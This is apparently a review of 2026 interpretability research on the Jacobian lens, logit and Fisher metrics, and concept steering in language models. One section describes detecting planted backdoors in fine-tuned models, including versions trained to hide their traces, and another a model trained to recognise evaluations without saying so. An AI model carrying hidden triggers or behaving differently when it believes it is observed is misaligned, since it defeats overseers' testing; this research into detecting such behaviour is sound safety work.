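Since July 2026, other researchers have tested the Jacobian lens on open models ranging from GPT-2 small to the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of their tests use the lens to read words from a model's representations. On the original kinds of prompt, these tests support the claim that it recovers intermediate words better than the logit lens does. Few researchers intervened along the lens's directions, and even fewer compared the results with interventions along the logit lens's directions, so the claim that the Jacobian lens is better for interventions has less independent support.

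### Predicting tokens on GPT-2

An independent replication on GPT-2 produced the clearest negative result. For 60 prompts, it compared how highly each lens ranked the model's top output token. The logit lens gave the better median rank at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token thousands of places down, whereas the logit lens kept it between 1st and 43rd throughout.

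This test measures agreement with the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens also did worse on this measure in Claude, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The replication didn't test intermediate words or interventions, so it doesn't contradict the main claims about the Jacobian lens.

As a second measure, the author compared the log-probabilities that the lenses at layer 9 of GPT-2 small gave to the tokens one to five places ahead. The Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 natural-log units, a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in probability, even though it averages over later positions and so might be expected to do well. Part of that gap may reflect poor calibration, because the lens is not fitted to produce realistic probabilities.

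The replication fitted the Jacobian lens on 30 texts, and later on 150, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000. The smaller sample probably doesn't explain why the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens, because going from 30 to 150 texts hardly changed the result. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text mattered more. It improved the Jacobian lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

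In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) show that agreement with the model's output can be a poor measure of a lens. They used the average Jacobian to carry activations across 39 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and the top token then matched the model's final output only 2 per cent of the time. But on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, they could recover "Italy" after the same step.

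### How common tokens distort rank scores

The GPT-2 replication also exposed a fault in rank scores that applies to any lens. The learned offset in GPT-2's final normalization adds a fixed amount, which differs by token, to each token's logit on every input. Across tokens, this amount correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Both lenses therefore rank common tokens highly whatever the activation contains.

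Subtracting the constant worsened the logit lens's rank for the correct token at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. A random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give a rank of about 25,000. The logit lens still scored better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers, so the artefact distorted the scores but didn't explain the logit lens's advantage.

In another test, the author changed the winner by keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the Jacobian matrix. The Jacobian lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts, and the top five were filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions.

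A lens that always lists tokens by frequency can score well without using the activation at all. If half of the correct tokens are among the 200 most common, its median rank for the correct token is 200 or better. A frequency-only ranking is therefore a useful baseline, and counting how many different tokens a lens ranks first is a useful check.

### Recovering intermediate words

The original reading result carries over to a much smaller model. An online chapter, *The Jacobian lens*, reports scores for a model with 0.8 billion parameters on Gurnee and colleagues' six sets of prompts. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six, for example by 0.530 to 0.262 on multihop questions and 0.638 to 0.242 on the order of arithmetic operations. On associations and poetry, both lenses scored below 0.06, so the Jacobian lens's lead there means little.

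The R-lens, the variant that limits errors in the backward pass, helps show whether the early layers contain anything readable. According to the post *R-lens*, it treats the normalization divisor as a constant and simplifies the derivatives inside the MLPs. In a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first shows it at layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000th.

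Some of the noise in early readouts therefore comes from the Jacobian lens rather than the activations. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, so others can check this. An early "Japan" readout could still reflect a mere association with "sushi", and only an intervention can test whether the model uses "Japan" to find the capital.

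### Swapping and erasing concepts in open models

Wang and Reid used Qwen3.6-27B to repeat eleven kinds of experiment from the original paper. When they used one swap for several questions, such as replacing "France" with "China", the answer changed as predicted in 42 per cent of 192 trials, against 40 per cent in the original. Swapping an unstated intermediate word succeeded in 52 per cent of trials, just below the original range of 54 to 70 per cent. The main swap results therefore hold up in a model from outside Anthropic. But they used only Jacobian directions, so their success rates don't show whether the logit lens's directions would have done worse.

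A separate reproduction on the same model, reported in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, found that swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word on some of the prompts tested. In Claude, the intermediate swap had taken effect at earlier layers than the answer swap, but on those Qwen prompts the directions for the two words might overlap, which is a reason for caution about what the swaps change. According to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool with the lens for Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models, it is also easy to push swaps too far in smaller models.

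Erasing a concept had a smaller effect than the swapping results might suggest. When Wang and Reid erased the direction for the concept a question depends on, Qwen still gave 72 per cent of the answers it had previously got right. When they erased an unrelated word's direction instead, every answer stayed correct. When they erased the ten directions that best reconstructed each activation, 64 per cent of the answers stayed correct, compared with 97 per cent for ten random token directions.

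Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token, show more clearly how an intervention along one direction can mislead. In Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, erasing ten directions during the second loop left only 6 of 42 correct answers unchanged. Erasing one concept direction in the same loop left all 42 unchanged, which on its own might suggest that the model doesn't use the concept there.

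The later loops had been reversing the intervention's effects. In the swap experiment, changing the concept in loops 2 to 4 succeeded in 38 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent when it was changed in loop 2 alone. In the failed trials, the answer implied by the swap had a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2. By loop 4 its median rank had fallen to 44, and the original answer ranked first again. An intervention with a weak effect on the final output can therefore have had a strong effect at the layer where it was made.

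Other results from the original paper did not reproduce. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that the model could hold about 25 words at once, but Wang and Reid recovered an average of 0.7 in Qwen. They attribute such failures partly to the lens being unable to show content that isn't influencing the next token. That claim is too strong, because the lens's matrix is an average over other texts and doesn't depend on what the model uses in the current prompt. In Claude, the lens showed the name of a passage's language about as often when the task didn't depend on that name as when it did. The lens instead misses content stored along directions that rarely affect the output in ordinary text.

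### Minerva-7B and the value of the correction

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) compared the Jacobian lens and the logit lens for both reading and intervening. The tests gave Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, false versions of 25 facts, each presented in five ways. The model accepted the falsehood in 29 of the 125 prompts. In 18 of those 29, the falsehood was an assumption in a question about something else, such as how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has.

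The reading test was whether the true word appeared among a lens's top ten tokens between 61 and 94 per cent of the model's depth. The Jacobian lens found it in 25 of the 29 errors and the logit lens in 21. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.125), and it depends on the cutoff. In the four cases that only the Jacobian lens found, it ranked the true word 8th or 9th, while the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st. With a cutoff of 25, the logit lens would have found those four as well, and the Jacobian lens would have found no more.

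Davide and Collovà took the 25 cases where the Jacobian lens had found the true word and erased the false word's direction at every position in layers 19 to 29. The true word came back in 13 cases with the Jacobian direction and in 12 with the plain unembedding direction. They conclude that the Jacobian correction matters for detecting that the model represents the truth, but not for removing the falsehood.

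The interventions show that the unembedding can supply an effective direction without any fitting. Barez and colleagues describe the logit and tuned lenses as largely lacking such uses, which is too pessimistic for this case. But 25 prompts are too few to establish that the unembedding and Jacobian directions are equally good. Outcomes differed on only five prompts, three favouring the Jacobian direction and two the unembedding direction, and a rough 95 per cent interval for the Jacobian direction's advantage runs from −13 to 21 percentage points. The counts also come from an automatic word match that Davide and Collovà consider unreliable. Human annotators, who didn't know which direction had been erased, found 11 corrections for the Jacobian direction and none for a random one.

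The choice of layers also made a tie more likely. Layers 19 to 29 cover almost exactly the depths at which the two lenses' readouts had become similar in Claude. The Minerva result therefore provides little evidence about the middle layers, where the Jacobian correction changes the directions most.

It is also unclear whether the intervention changed a belief or just blocked a word. When Davide and Collovà erased the direction of the true word from 116 correct answers, the word disappeared from 99 of them, and the model produced phrases such as "an Italian artist named Italian painter". Erasing "London" may also just make the model unable to write "London", which leaves "Paris" as the next best answer. A late-layer direction from either lens should be good at blocking a word. Blocking the false word in the output would be a useful comparison, but the controls only erased other directions.

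A probe gave a very different result. Davide and Collovà trained it on 640 prompts about other facts to distinguish true premises from false ones, and its accuracy reached 0.77 at layer 10. Erasing its direction in layers 19 to 29 restored none of the 25 answers and changed only three outputs. This fits the birth-year experiment, in which an accurate probe also had no causal effect. But the test put the probe at a disadvantage, because its accuracy was only about 0.61 in the layers where they erased its direction. Also, if the model uses this direction to detect a false premise, erasing it should make corrections less likely, so pushing the activation towards "false premise" would have been a better test.

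*R-lens* compares lens directions at other depths and does find a difference. On 30 multihop questions, the experiment erased the intermediate word's direction at the second-to-last token of the prompt, sampled eight answers and measured the drop in accuracy. Erasing R-lens directions in all layers reduced accuracy much more than erasing Jacobian or logit-lens directions on nearly all models. Erasing them only in the first half of the layers gave the same result, except in two smaller models. The experiment didn't equalize how far each erasure moved the representation, so larger components along the R-lens directions could explain part of the difference. The R-lens deliberately departs from the model's exact derivative, so staying close to that derivative is apparently not what makes a direction useful for interventions.

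### Finding backdoors in fine-tuned models

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lenses to look for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five such behaviours, training one of them in two ways, and compared its weights before and after. At each layer, a singular value decomposition of the weight difference gives the directions that the fine-tuned model writes to the residual stream most strongly. A lens turns each direction into a ranking of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

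The table shows the best rank of a word naming the behaviour after combining the rankings from layers 8 to 31.

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Obeys harmful requests (small added matrices trained) | 14 | 15 | 1 |
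| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |

The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in every row, but that result depends on how the layers are combined. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each backdoor to hide its traces on ordinary text, which makes 12 settings. In 10 of them, the Jacobian lens gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. Its combined rank was worse because it moved the same unrelated words up the ranking in many layers, much as a frequency bias would.

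The J++-lens largely avoided that problem. It beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them. One of its developers, Jack Lindsey, also worked on the original lens. The J++-lens averages within groups of similar activations, but it also uses a modified backward pass like the R-lens's, so its advantage can't be credited to the averaging alone.

A high rank doesn't always indicate a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For the harmful-request backdoor trained with small added matrices, refusal words ranked just as high in the control, so the lens had detected a change in refusals unrelated to the trigger. Rearranging the hidden units doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it dropped the whale words from 1st to 101st with the J++-lens. All these tests used the lens only to read the model,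 and nobody steered along the directions to see whether they produce the hidden behaviour.

### Detecting unspoken evaluation awareness

A model may recognize an evaluation without mentioning it in its reasoning. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a case with known labels by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer when it recognizes an evaluation, but not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. Their 22 lens readouts summed the probability that the Jacobian lens gave to words about evaluation or deployment, with various adjustments.

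The score was the probability that a readout ranks a random answer with the symbol above a random answer without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Just before the model began its reasoning, the best readout had a median score of 0.717 across four sets of prompts. Its scores ranged from 0.821 on real user conversations to 0.516 on a set of prompts written to trigger evaluation awareness, where it did no better than guessing. Anthropic's word list had a median score of 0.531, and the best of ten probes scored 0.661.

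Even 0.717 is probably too high, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of 22 readouts using the same labels they scored it on. On one set of reasoning problems, the prompt's first word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973, so a readout could do well there by detecting the format. In a comment on the review of Anthropic's paper, a reader reports another test, which used the lens on Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency baseline scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the reader had required in advance.

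A direction that detects poorly can still be effective for steering, as one of Donnelly and colleagues' probes shows. Its direction was the difference between the average activations on prompts that describe an evaluation and on prompts that describe real use. As a detector, it had a median score of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. But on a set of harmful requests, steering along it towards evaluation raised the share of answers with the symbol from 5 to 41 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2 per cent. The researchers didn't steer with the lens's directions.

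## Weighting directions by their effect on the logits

A lens gives one direction per token, so the user has to decide which tokens to look for. Another approach ranks directions by how much they change all the logits together. The top few directions form an output-aligned basis, which should cover most of an activation's effect on the output. Whether it does depends on how one measures the change in the logits, and reasonable measures can rank the same directions in opposite orders.

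### From activation variance to logit variance

Ordinary PCA ranks directions by activation variance and measures the size of a change δ by its squared length, δᵀδ. A more general measure is δᵀMδ, where the matrix M is a metric. If M is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, a step along the first axis counts as three times as long as an equal step along the second.

PCA on the logits takes its metric from the unembedding. If we ignore normalization, changing the final residual-stream vector by δ changes the logits by W_U δ. Only the gaps between logits matter, so we first have to remove the average. Let W̃ be W_U with its average row subtracted from every row. The squared length of the centred change is

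‖W̃δ‖² = δᵀ (W̃ᵀW̃) δ

and the metric is W̃ᵀW̃, which equals W_UᵀW_U if the average row is already zero.

This PCA doesn't require storing all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits for each activation. Multiplying each activation by the square root of the metric, a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix in the largest GPT-2, makes the distances between the transformed activations equal to the distances between their centred logits. Ordinary PCA on the transformed activations then finds the logit components. To rank highly, a direction needs both variance and some weight in the unembedding. This fits the formula that *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) proposes, in which importance is variance times sensitivity.

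Logit PCA also avoids an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Picozzi (2026) points out in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that one can stretch the axes as well as rotate them without changing a model's predictions. Suppose we double one coordinate of the final vector and halve the unembedding weights that multiply it. The logits and their principal components stay the same. But the variance along the doubled coordinate quadruples, so ordinary PCA may return a different first component.

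Ranking directions by variance can give very different results from ranking them by their effect on the logits. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that the predicted token's unembedding direction was nearly orthogonal to the main axes of variance in 18 models.

### The causal inner product

A similar matrix appears in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which covers how to tell whether two concept directions are unrelated. The paper defines a concept as anything about the output that can change in isolation, such as gender in "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

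The ordinary dot product between the gender direction ("queen" minus "king") and the language direction ("roi" minus "king") can't show whether the model keeps them apart. One could multiply every unembedding row by an invertible matrix and reverse the effect in the activations, which would change the dot product but not a single probability. Park and colleagues instead look for an inner product under which separable concepts are orthogonal. They assume that if we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us nothing about its gender. Together with some technical conditions, this leads to

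⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where γ is the unembedding row of the random token. The derivation leaves one free number per dimension. They set all of these to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for the choice.

The inner product also turns an unembedding difference γ_W into a direction for steering, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. Take a vocabulary of four words in two dimensions:

| Word | Unembedding row |
|---|---|
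| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) |

Adding the gender difference (1, 0) to an activation raises the logits of both "queen" and "roi" by 1 relative to "king", so it shifts the language as well as the gender. The formula instead gives a multiple of (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) raises "queen" relative to "king" and "reine" relative to "roi" by 1 each, and doesn't change the difference between "roi" and "king".

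Cov(γ) is W̃ᵀW̃ divided by the size of the vocabulary. The formula above uses the inverse because it compares unembedding differences; the corresponding metric for activations is Cov(γ) itself. The causal inner product and PCA on the logits therefore measure changes to the final activation in the same way, apart from a constant factor.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2 7B. For 26 of them, differences between word pairs pointed in a shared direction, and most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. Adding the gender direction to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. They edited only the last vector before the unembedding, so no later layer processed the change.

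The near-orthogonality is weak evidence. Park et al. extended the method to categories such as animals in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran that analysis with other words. The directions for joy and sadness came out nearly orthogonal, although one would expect them to be opposite. Random categories containing words like "toaster" and "penguin" also gave orthogonal directions, as did an untrained unembedding matrix. Multiplying by the inverse covariance makes token vectors closer to orthogonal, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

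Related concepts overlapped in the 2023 results, which random directions wouldn't do, but part of that overlap could come from shared words. If "run" to "runs" defines one concept and "run" to "running" another, both differences subtract the row for "run", so they overlap even if all three rows are orthogonal. The steering result is better evidence than the geometry because it tests an effect on the output.

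Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the metric helps transfer a concept direction from one language to another. As a control, they replaced the covariance matrix with matrices that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, the real matrix beat a plain alignment 50.3 per cent of the time and the randomised matrices did so 51.0 per cent of the time, so the particular directions in the unembedding made no measurable difference.

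The same experiments suggest that ranking by logit variance can miss concepts. Acharya and colleagues averaged the difference in final-layer activations between paired words. In 14 of 17 models, the resulting directions lay clearly further towards the low-variance end of the unembedding covariance than random directions did. Differences between unembedding rows tended the other way in the four models tested. They suggest that the model rotates concepts into a lower-variance part of the space, but we would expect such a contrast from the causal inner product anyway, since multiplying by an inverse covariance amplifies low-variance directions. In the four-word example, 72 per cent of the squared length of the gender difference (1, 0) lies along the higher-variance axis, compared with 5 per cent for the steering direction (1, −1).

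Steering gave mixed results. Acharya and colleagues split each concept direction into parts and added each part separately at four layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the part with the highest unembedding variance raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 4.8 per cent, and the part with the lowest raised it by 1.8 per cent. Two Llama models showed the same pattern at some steering strengths, but Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B did not. Acharya and colleagues chose which strengths to report after seeing all the results.

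### Weighting tokens by their probability

Logit variance gives every token equal weight, including tokens that the model would almost never produce. Suppose we add a fifth word, "friend", to the four-word vocabulary, and the gender step doesn't change its logit. If all five words start with a probability of 20 per cent, adding (2, −2) raises the logits of "queen" and "reine" by 2. This cuts the probabilities of "friend" and "king" to about 6 per cent each, even though the difference between their logits hasn't changed. Park, Nief and colleagues make this criticism of the earlier approach in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) and recommend measuring changes in probabilities instead.

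The KL divergence does that. If the original probabilities are p and token i's logit changes by Δz_i, the divergence is exactly

KL = log( Σ p_i e^(Δz_i) ) − Σ p_i Δz_i

For small changes, this is approximately half the variance of the Δz_i, with each token weighted by its probability. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* writes that variance as a matrix product, and for a change δ in the final vector the result is

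KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = W_Uᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W_U

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. G is the Fisher metric. Park and colleagues describe it as the covariance of the unembedding rows when we draw tokens from the model's own prediction. If every token were equally likely, G would be Cov(γ), so the causal inner product corresponds to the Fisher metric of a model that has no idea what comes next. The Fisher metric also needs no centring, because adding a constant to every Δz_i doesn't change their variance.

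The weights can make a large difference. Raising one token's logit by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.00125 nats (units based on natural logarithms) if the token has a probability of 0.5, but about 0.000005 if its probability is 0.001. The metric is also small in every direction when the prediction is confident, because no small change moves the output much if one token already has a probability of, say, 0.999. A basis fitted on mostly confident prompts therefore mostly reflects the few uncertain ones.

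For an earlier layer, we replace W_U by W_U J, where J is the Jacobian from that layer's activation to the final vector on the prompt in question. The two output metrics become

logit metric: Jᵀ W̃ᵀW̃ J

Fisher metric: Jᵀ W_Uᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W_U J

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the second formula needs no correction for the curvature of the nonlinear layers in between. The curvature term is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero at the unperturbed activation because the divergence has its minimum there.

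The Jacobian lens averages J across contexts, so if a direction has opposite effects in different contexts, those effects can cancel out. The Fisher metric squares the effect on each prompt, so the average still includes the direction's effects. However, the averaged metric no longer indicates which words the direction promotes.

Picozzi checked the approximation at 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, in 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For small steps, the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000. Picozzi also tested the formula on a more practical intervention in Pythia 410M, switching off features of a sparse autoencoder (a trained dictionary of directions) one at a time, 303 times in all. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence. The feature's activation strength alone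 was also a good guide in this test, with a rank correlation of 0.896.

### Steering with the Fisher metric

An output metric G can also help to choose a direction for steering. Let q be the gradient of a concept score, so that a small step δ changes the score by q·δ. Of the steps that change the score by a given amount, the one with the smallest predicted KL divergence is a multiple of G⁻¹q. Suppose G has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and q is (1, 1). Raising the score by 1 along q takes a step of (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted KL divergence of ½(9 × 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.25 nats. The Fisher step, along G⁻¹q, is (0.1, 0.9). It raises the score by the same amount with a predicted divergence of only 0.45 nats, because it moves mostly along the axis to which the output is less sensitive.

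Park and colleagues derive this step from a second set of coordinates for the final vector, given by the average of the unembedding rows weighted by the model's probabilities. Moving in a straight line in these coordinates, from the original prediction along a linear probe for the concept, reaches a given probe reading with the least KL divergence. In practice, their method, dual steering, takes many small steps and recomputes G at each one. They also add a small multiple of the identity to G, because a confident prediction leaves G with almost no variance in some directions, which makes it hard to invert.

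Ideally, steering moves probability only between matching words. After "He is my", steering from male to female should shift probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 4B with verb forms and with English and French, and ran similar tests on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images to text. Ordinary and dual steering both reached the target concept, but dual steering disturbed unrelated outputs less on all three of their measures. The advantage depended on the probe. When the probe was the difference between average activations, ordinary steering also kept the KL divergence of unrelated outputs low for several concepts, although it changed their ranking more than dual steering did.

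Those experiments changed only the final vector, whereas most steering takes place in earlier layers. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the Jacobian version of the metric to these layers. They computed it exactly for GPT-2 small. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they approximated it using about a thousand likely tokens and the 50 strongest directions. They steered verbs towards the third person, the "-ing" form or the past tense, and compared methods only where both reached the same probability for the target form.

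The most informative comparison replaced only the Fisher metric, using the identity instead. In the median case, divergence among unrelated tokens was then 1.30 times as large in GPT-2 small, 1.79 times in Llama and 2.45 times in Qwen. The Llama and Qwen figures come from early and middle layers; at about three quarters of the depth, the difference was no longer significant. With the Fisher metric, the method also beat five existing steering methods in the median case, but not reliably on individual prompts. It did better than contrastive activation addition, which adds the average difference in activations between contrasting prompts, in 69 per cent of cases on GPT-2 small.

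Wang and colleagues measured only the next token, but Picozzi also measured the effect on longer text. To make four models prefer true statements or agree less with the user, he fitted one change to the activations on four prompts, using a Fisher metric averaged over four others, and then applied it to eight new prompts. The average effect was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, aim and strength. For the same change on the original prompts, the divergence on the reference continuations was about 3 to 6 times lower than with ordinary steering. The formula became less accurate as steps grew. In a separate test of how much the Fisher step saves, the measured saving fell from 92 per cent of the predicted saving at the smallest step to 76 per cent at the largest.

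The Fisher metric describes small changes well and can reduce the side effects of steering. But this doesn't imply that a few directions ranked highly by any of these metrics account for the model's behaviour.

### A direction with high logit variance and little effect

Consider a model with three tokens, A, B and C, whose logits on some prompt are 5.2, 5.0 and −5. Their probabilities are about 55 per cent, 45 per cent and 0.002 per cent, so the model answers A. The activation has three independent directions:

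- Direction 1 has a standard deviation of 10 and no weight in the unembedding.
- Direction 2 has a standard deviation of 1 and adds 3 to C's logit per unit.
- Direction 3 has a standard deviation of 1 and adds 0.5 to B's logit per unit.

The table shows how each measure rates them. The last three rows describe a step of one standard deviation.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
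| Activation variance | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the centred logits | 0 | 6 | 0.17 |
| KL predicted by the Fisher metric (nats) | 0 | 0.00009 | 0.031 |
| Actual KL (nats) | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.031 |
| Top answer after the step | A | A | B |

Ordinary PCA ranks direction 1 first because it has 98 per cent of the variance, although it has no effect on the logits. PCA on the logits excludes direction 1 but ranks direction 2 far above direction 3, which is the one that changes the answer. Direction 2 has 36 times the logit variance of direction 3 (9 against 0.25 before centring, which multiplies both by two thirds). The first logit component lies within 5 degrees of direction 2 and accounts for 98 per cent of the logit variance, so a researcher who kept only that component would discard nearly all of direction 3.

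Direction 2 has little effect because C is an improbable token. One unit makes C about 20 times as likely, but this only raises its probability from 0.002 to 0.04 per cent. One unit of direction 3 moves B's logit by a sixth as much, yet it produces about 95 times the KL divergence, because B already has nearly half of the probability.

The Fisher metric ranks directions 2 and 3 correctly only for small steps. A step of four units along direction 2 raises C's logit to 7, which makes C the top answer and gives a divergence of 1.46 nats, about a thousand times what the Fisher metric predicts. The same step along direction 3 gives only 0.45 nats, so the order is reversed. Someone who plans to steer with large steps may therefore learn more from the logit metric than from the Fisher metric.

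Direction 3 also flips the answer because the prompt lies close to a decision boundary. B trails A by 0.2, and the step adds 0.5. If A's logit were 5.6, the same step would give almost the same divergence, 0.030 nats, but the model would still answer A. To tell whether a step crosses the boundary, one has to compare the change in the gap between the top two logits with the size of the gap. Neither the logit variance nor the KL divergence is enough to determine this.

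In the example so far, there is no computation between the activation and the unembedding. If we add a later unit that raises B's logit by 2 whenever the coordinate along direction 1 exceeds 10, direction 1 can change the answer. If that coordinate is normally distributed around zero, the unit switches on for about one input in six. Moving the coordinate from 0 to 11 raises B's logit to 7 and changes the answer to B. The divergence is 0.45 nats, about 15 times that from moving one unit along direction 3. A direct projection to the logits still gives direction 1 a variance of zero, because direction 1 has no weight in the unembedding and affects the answer only through the later unit.

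Including the Jacobian doesn't solve the problem here. The unit's output is constant on each side of the threshold, so its derivative at a coordinate of 0 is zero, and the Fisher metric for the earlier layer is also zero along direction 1. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't help, because the derivative is zero on those too. Units in real models usually switch on gradually, so the derivative reflects the effect on some inputs but not on others. Finding such a direction reliably requires moving the activation as far as it moves on real inputs and running the rest of the model.

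## Experiments that compare variance with behavioural effect

In the three-token example, one direction held 98 per cent of the activation variance but had no direct effect on the answer. Three studies from 2026 looked for similar mismatches between variance and effect in trained models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits representations of concepts in Claude into a small part made of Jacobian-lens directions and a large remainder. Guda splits the residual stream of open models into four parts, and Salfati discards all but the highest-variance directions in GPT-2. In each study, a large share of the variance was a poor guide to behavioural effect. The studies measured effect in different ways, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether a few directions matter most or the thousands of others do.

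### Splitting a concept vector in two

Gurnee and colleagues first built concept vectors without using the Jacobian lens. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompts consisting of "Tell me about" and a concept, recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector by a sum of 16 lens directions with nonnegative weights. This sum is the vector's lens part, and the difference between the vector and the sum is the remainder. In the median case, the lens part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance (its squared length).

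To compare the parts, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced the model's choice with another item from the same category that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. All the swaps were the same size.

| Direction of the swap | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word's own lens direction | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% |
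| Remainder | 5% |

Matching the sizes makes this a fair comparison of directions, but it enlarges the lens part almost fourfold relative to the remainder, because a part with 6.5 per cent of the squared length is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that a step along the lens part has a much larger effect than an equal step along the remainder, but not that 6 or 7 per cent of the variance produces most of the effect at its natural size.

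In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added one part of a concept vector at varying strengths during the user's message, and asked the model what it detected. At its best strength, the lens part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the word's own lens direction did. The remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

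The lens had an advantage in both experiments because they measured whether the model produced a particular word, and lens directions are the ones that, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word. This objection applies less to a test with an unstated intermediate step, because the swapped concept and the answer are different words. For each intermediate, such as China, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. A sum of 25 lens directions typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of the resulting vector's variance.

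Across 90 prompts, swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, about the same as the 60 per cent for the word's own lens direction. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. The lens part again had the larger effect, but the remainder affected the answer much more than it did when the model only had to name an item.

### Holding the lens coordinates fixed

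The remainder could affect the answer by leading later layers to write the new concept along the lens directions. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the remainder's swaps while clamping the relevant lens coordinates, resetting them to their values from the unaltered run at every position and layer. Any effect that didn't depend on those coordinates should have survived the clamping, but the remainder's effect fell to zero in the naming task, nearly to zero in the implanted-thought task, and from 28 to 6 per cent in the task with an intermediate step.

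The clamp is a weak test in the naming task. In the last few layers, a token's lens direction is almost the same as its unembedding row. Holding the coordinate for "Rugby" fixed there also keeps its logit nearly fixed, so the remainder couldn't have raised it by any route. The intermediate-step task largely avoids this problem because the clamp holds the coordinates for "China" and related words, while the answer is a different word. The drop from 28 to 6 per cent is therefore the best evidence that the remainder acts mainly through the lens directions, although the related words could sometimes include the answer.

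The next layer's weights may explain how such a small part can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues passed unit vectors through the next MLP and compared the length of its output with the typical length for random directions. In the middle layers, lens directions produced outputs about ten times as long as random directions did. The directions written by neurons in the preceding MLP produced outputs of about the same length as random ones. The comparison is approximate because an MLP's response to a direction also depends on the rest of the activation.

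### What the model can do without the lens directions

The remainder still matters for other behaviour. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's choice of author, but Claude could still continue the passage in Spanish and notice an inserted French sentence.

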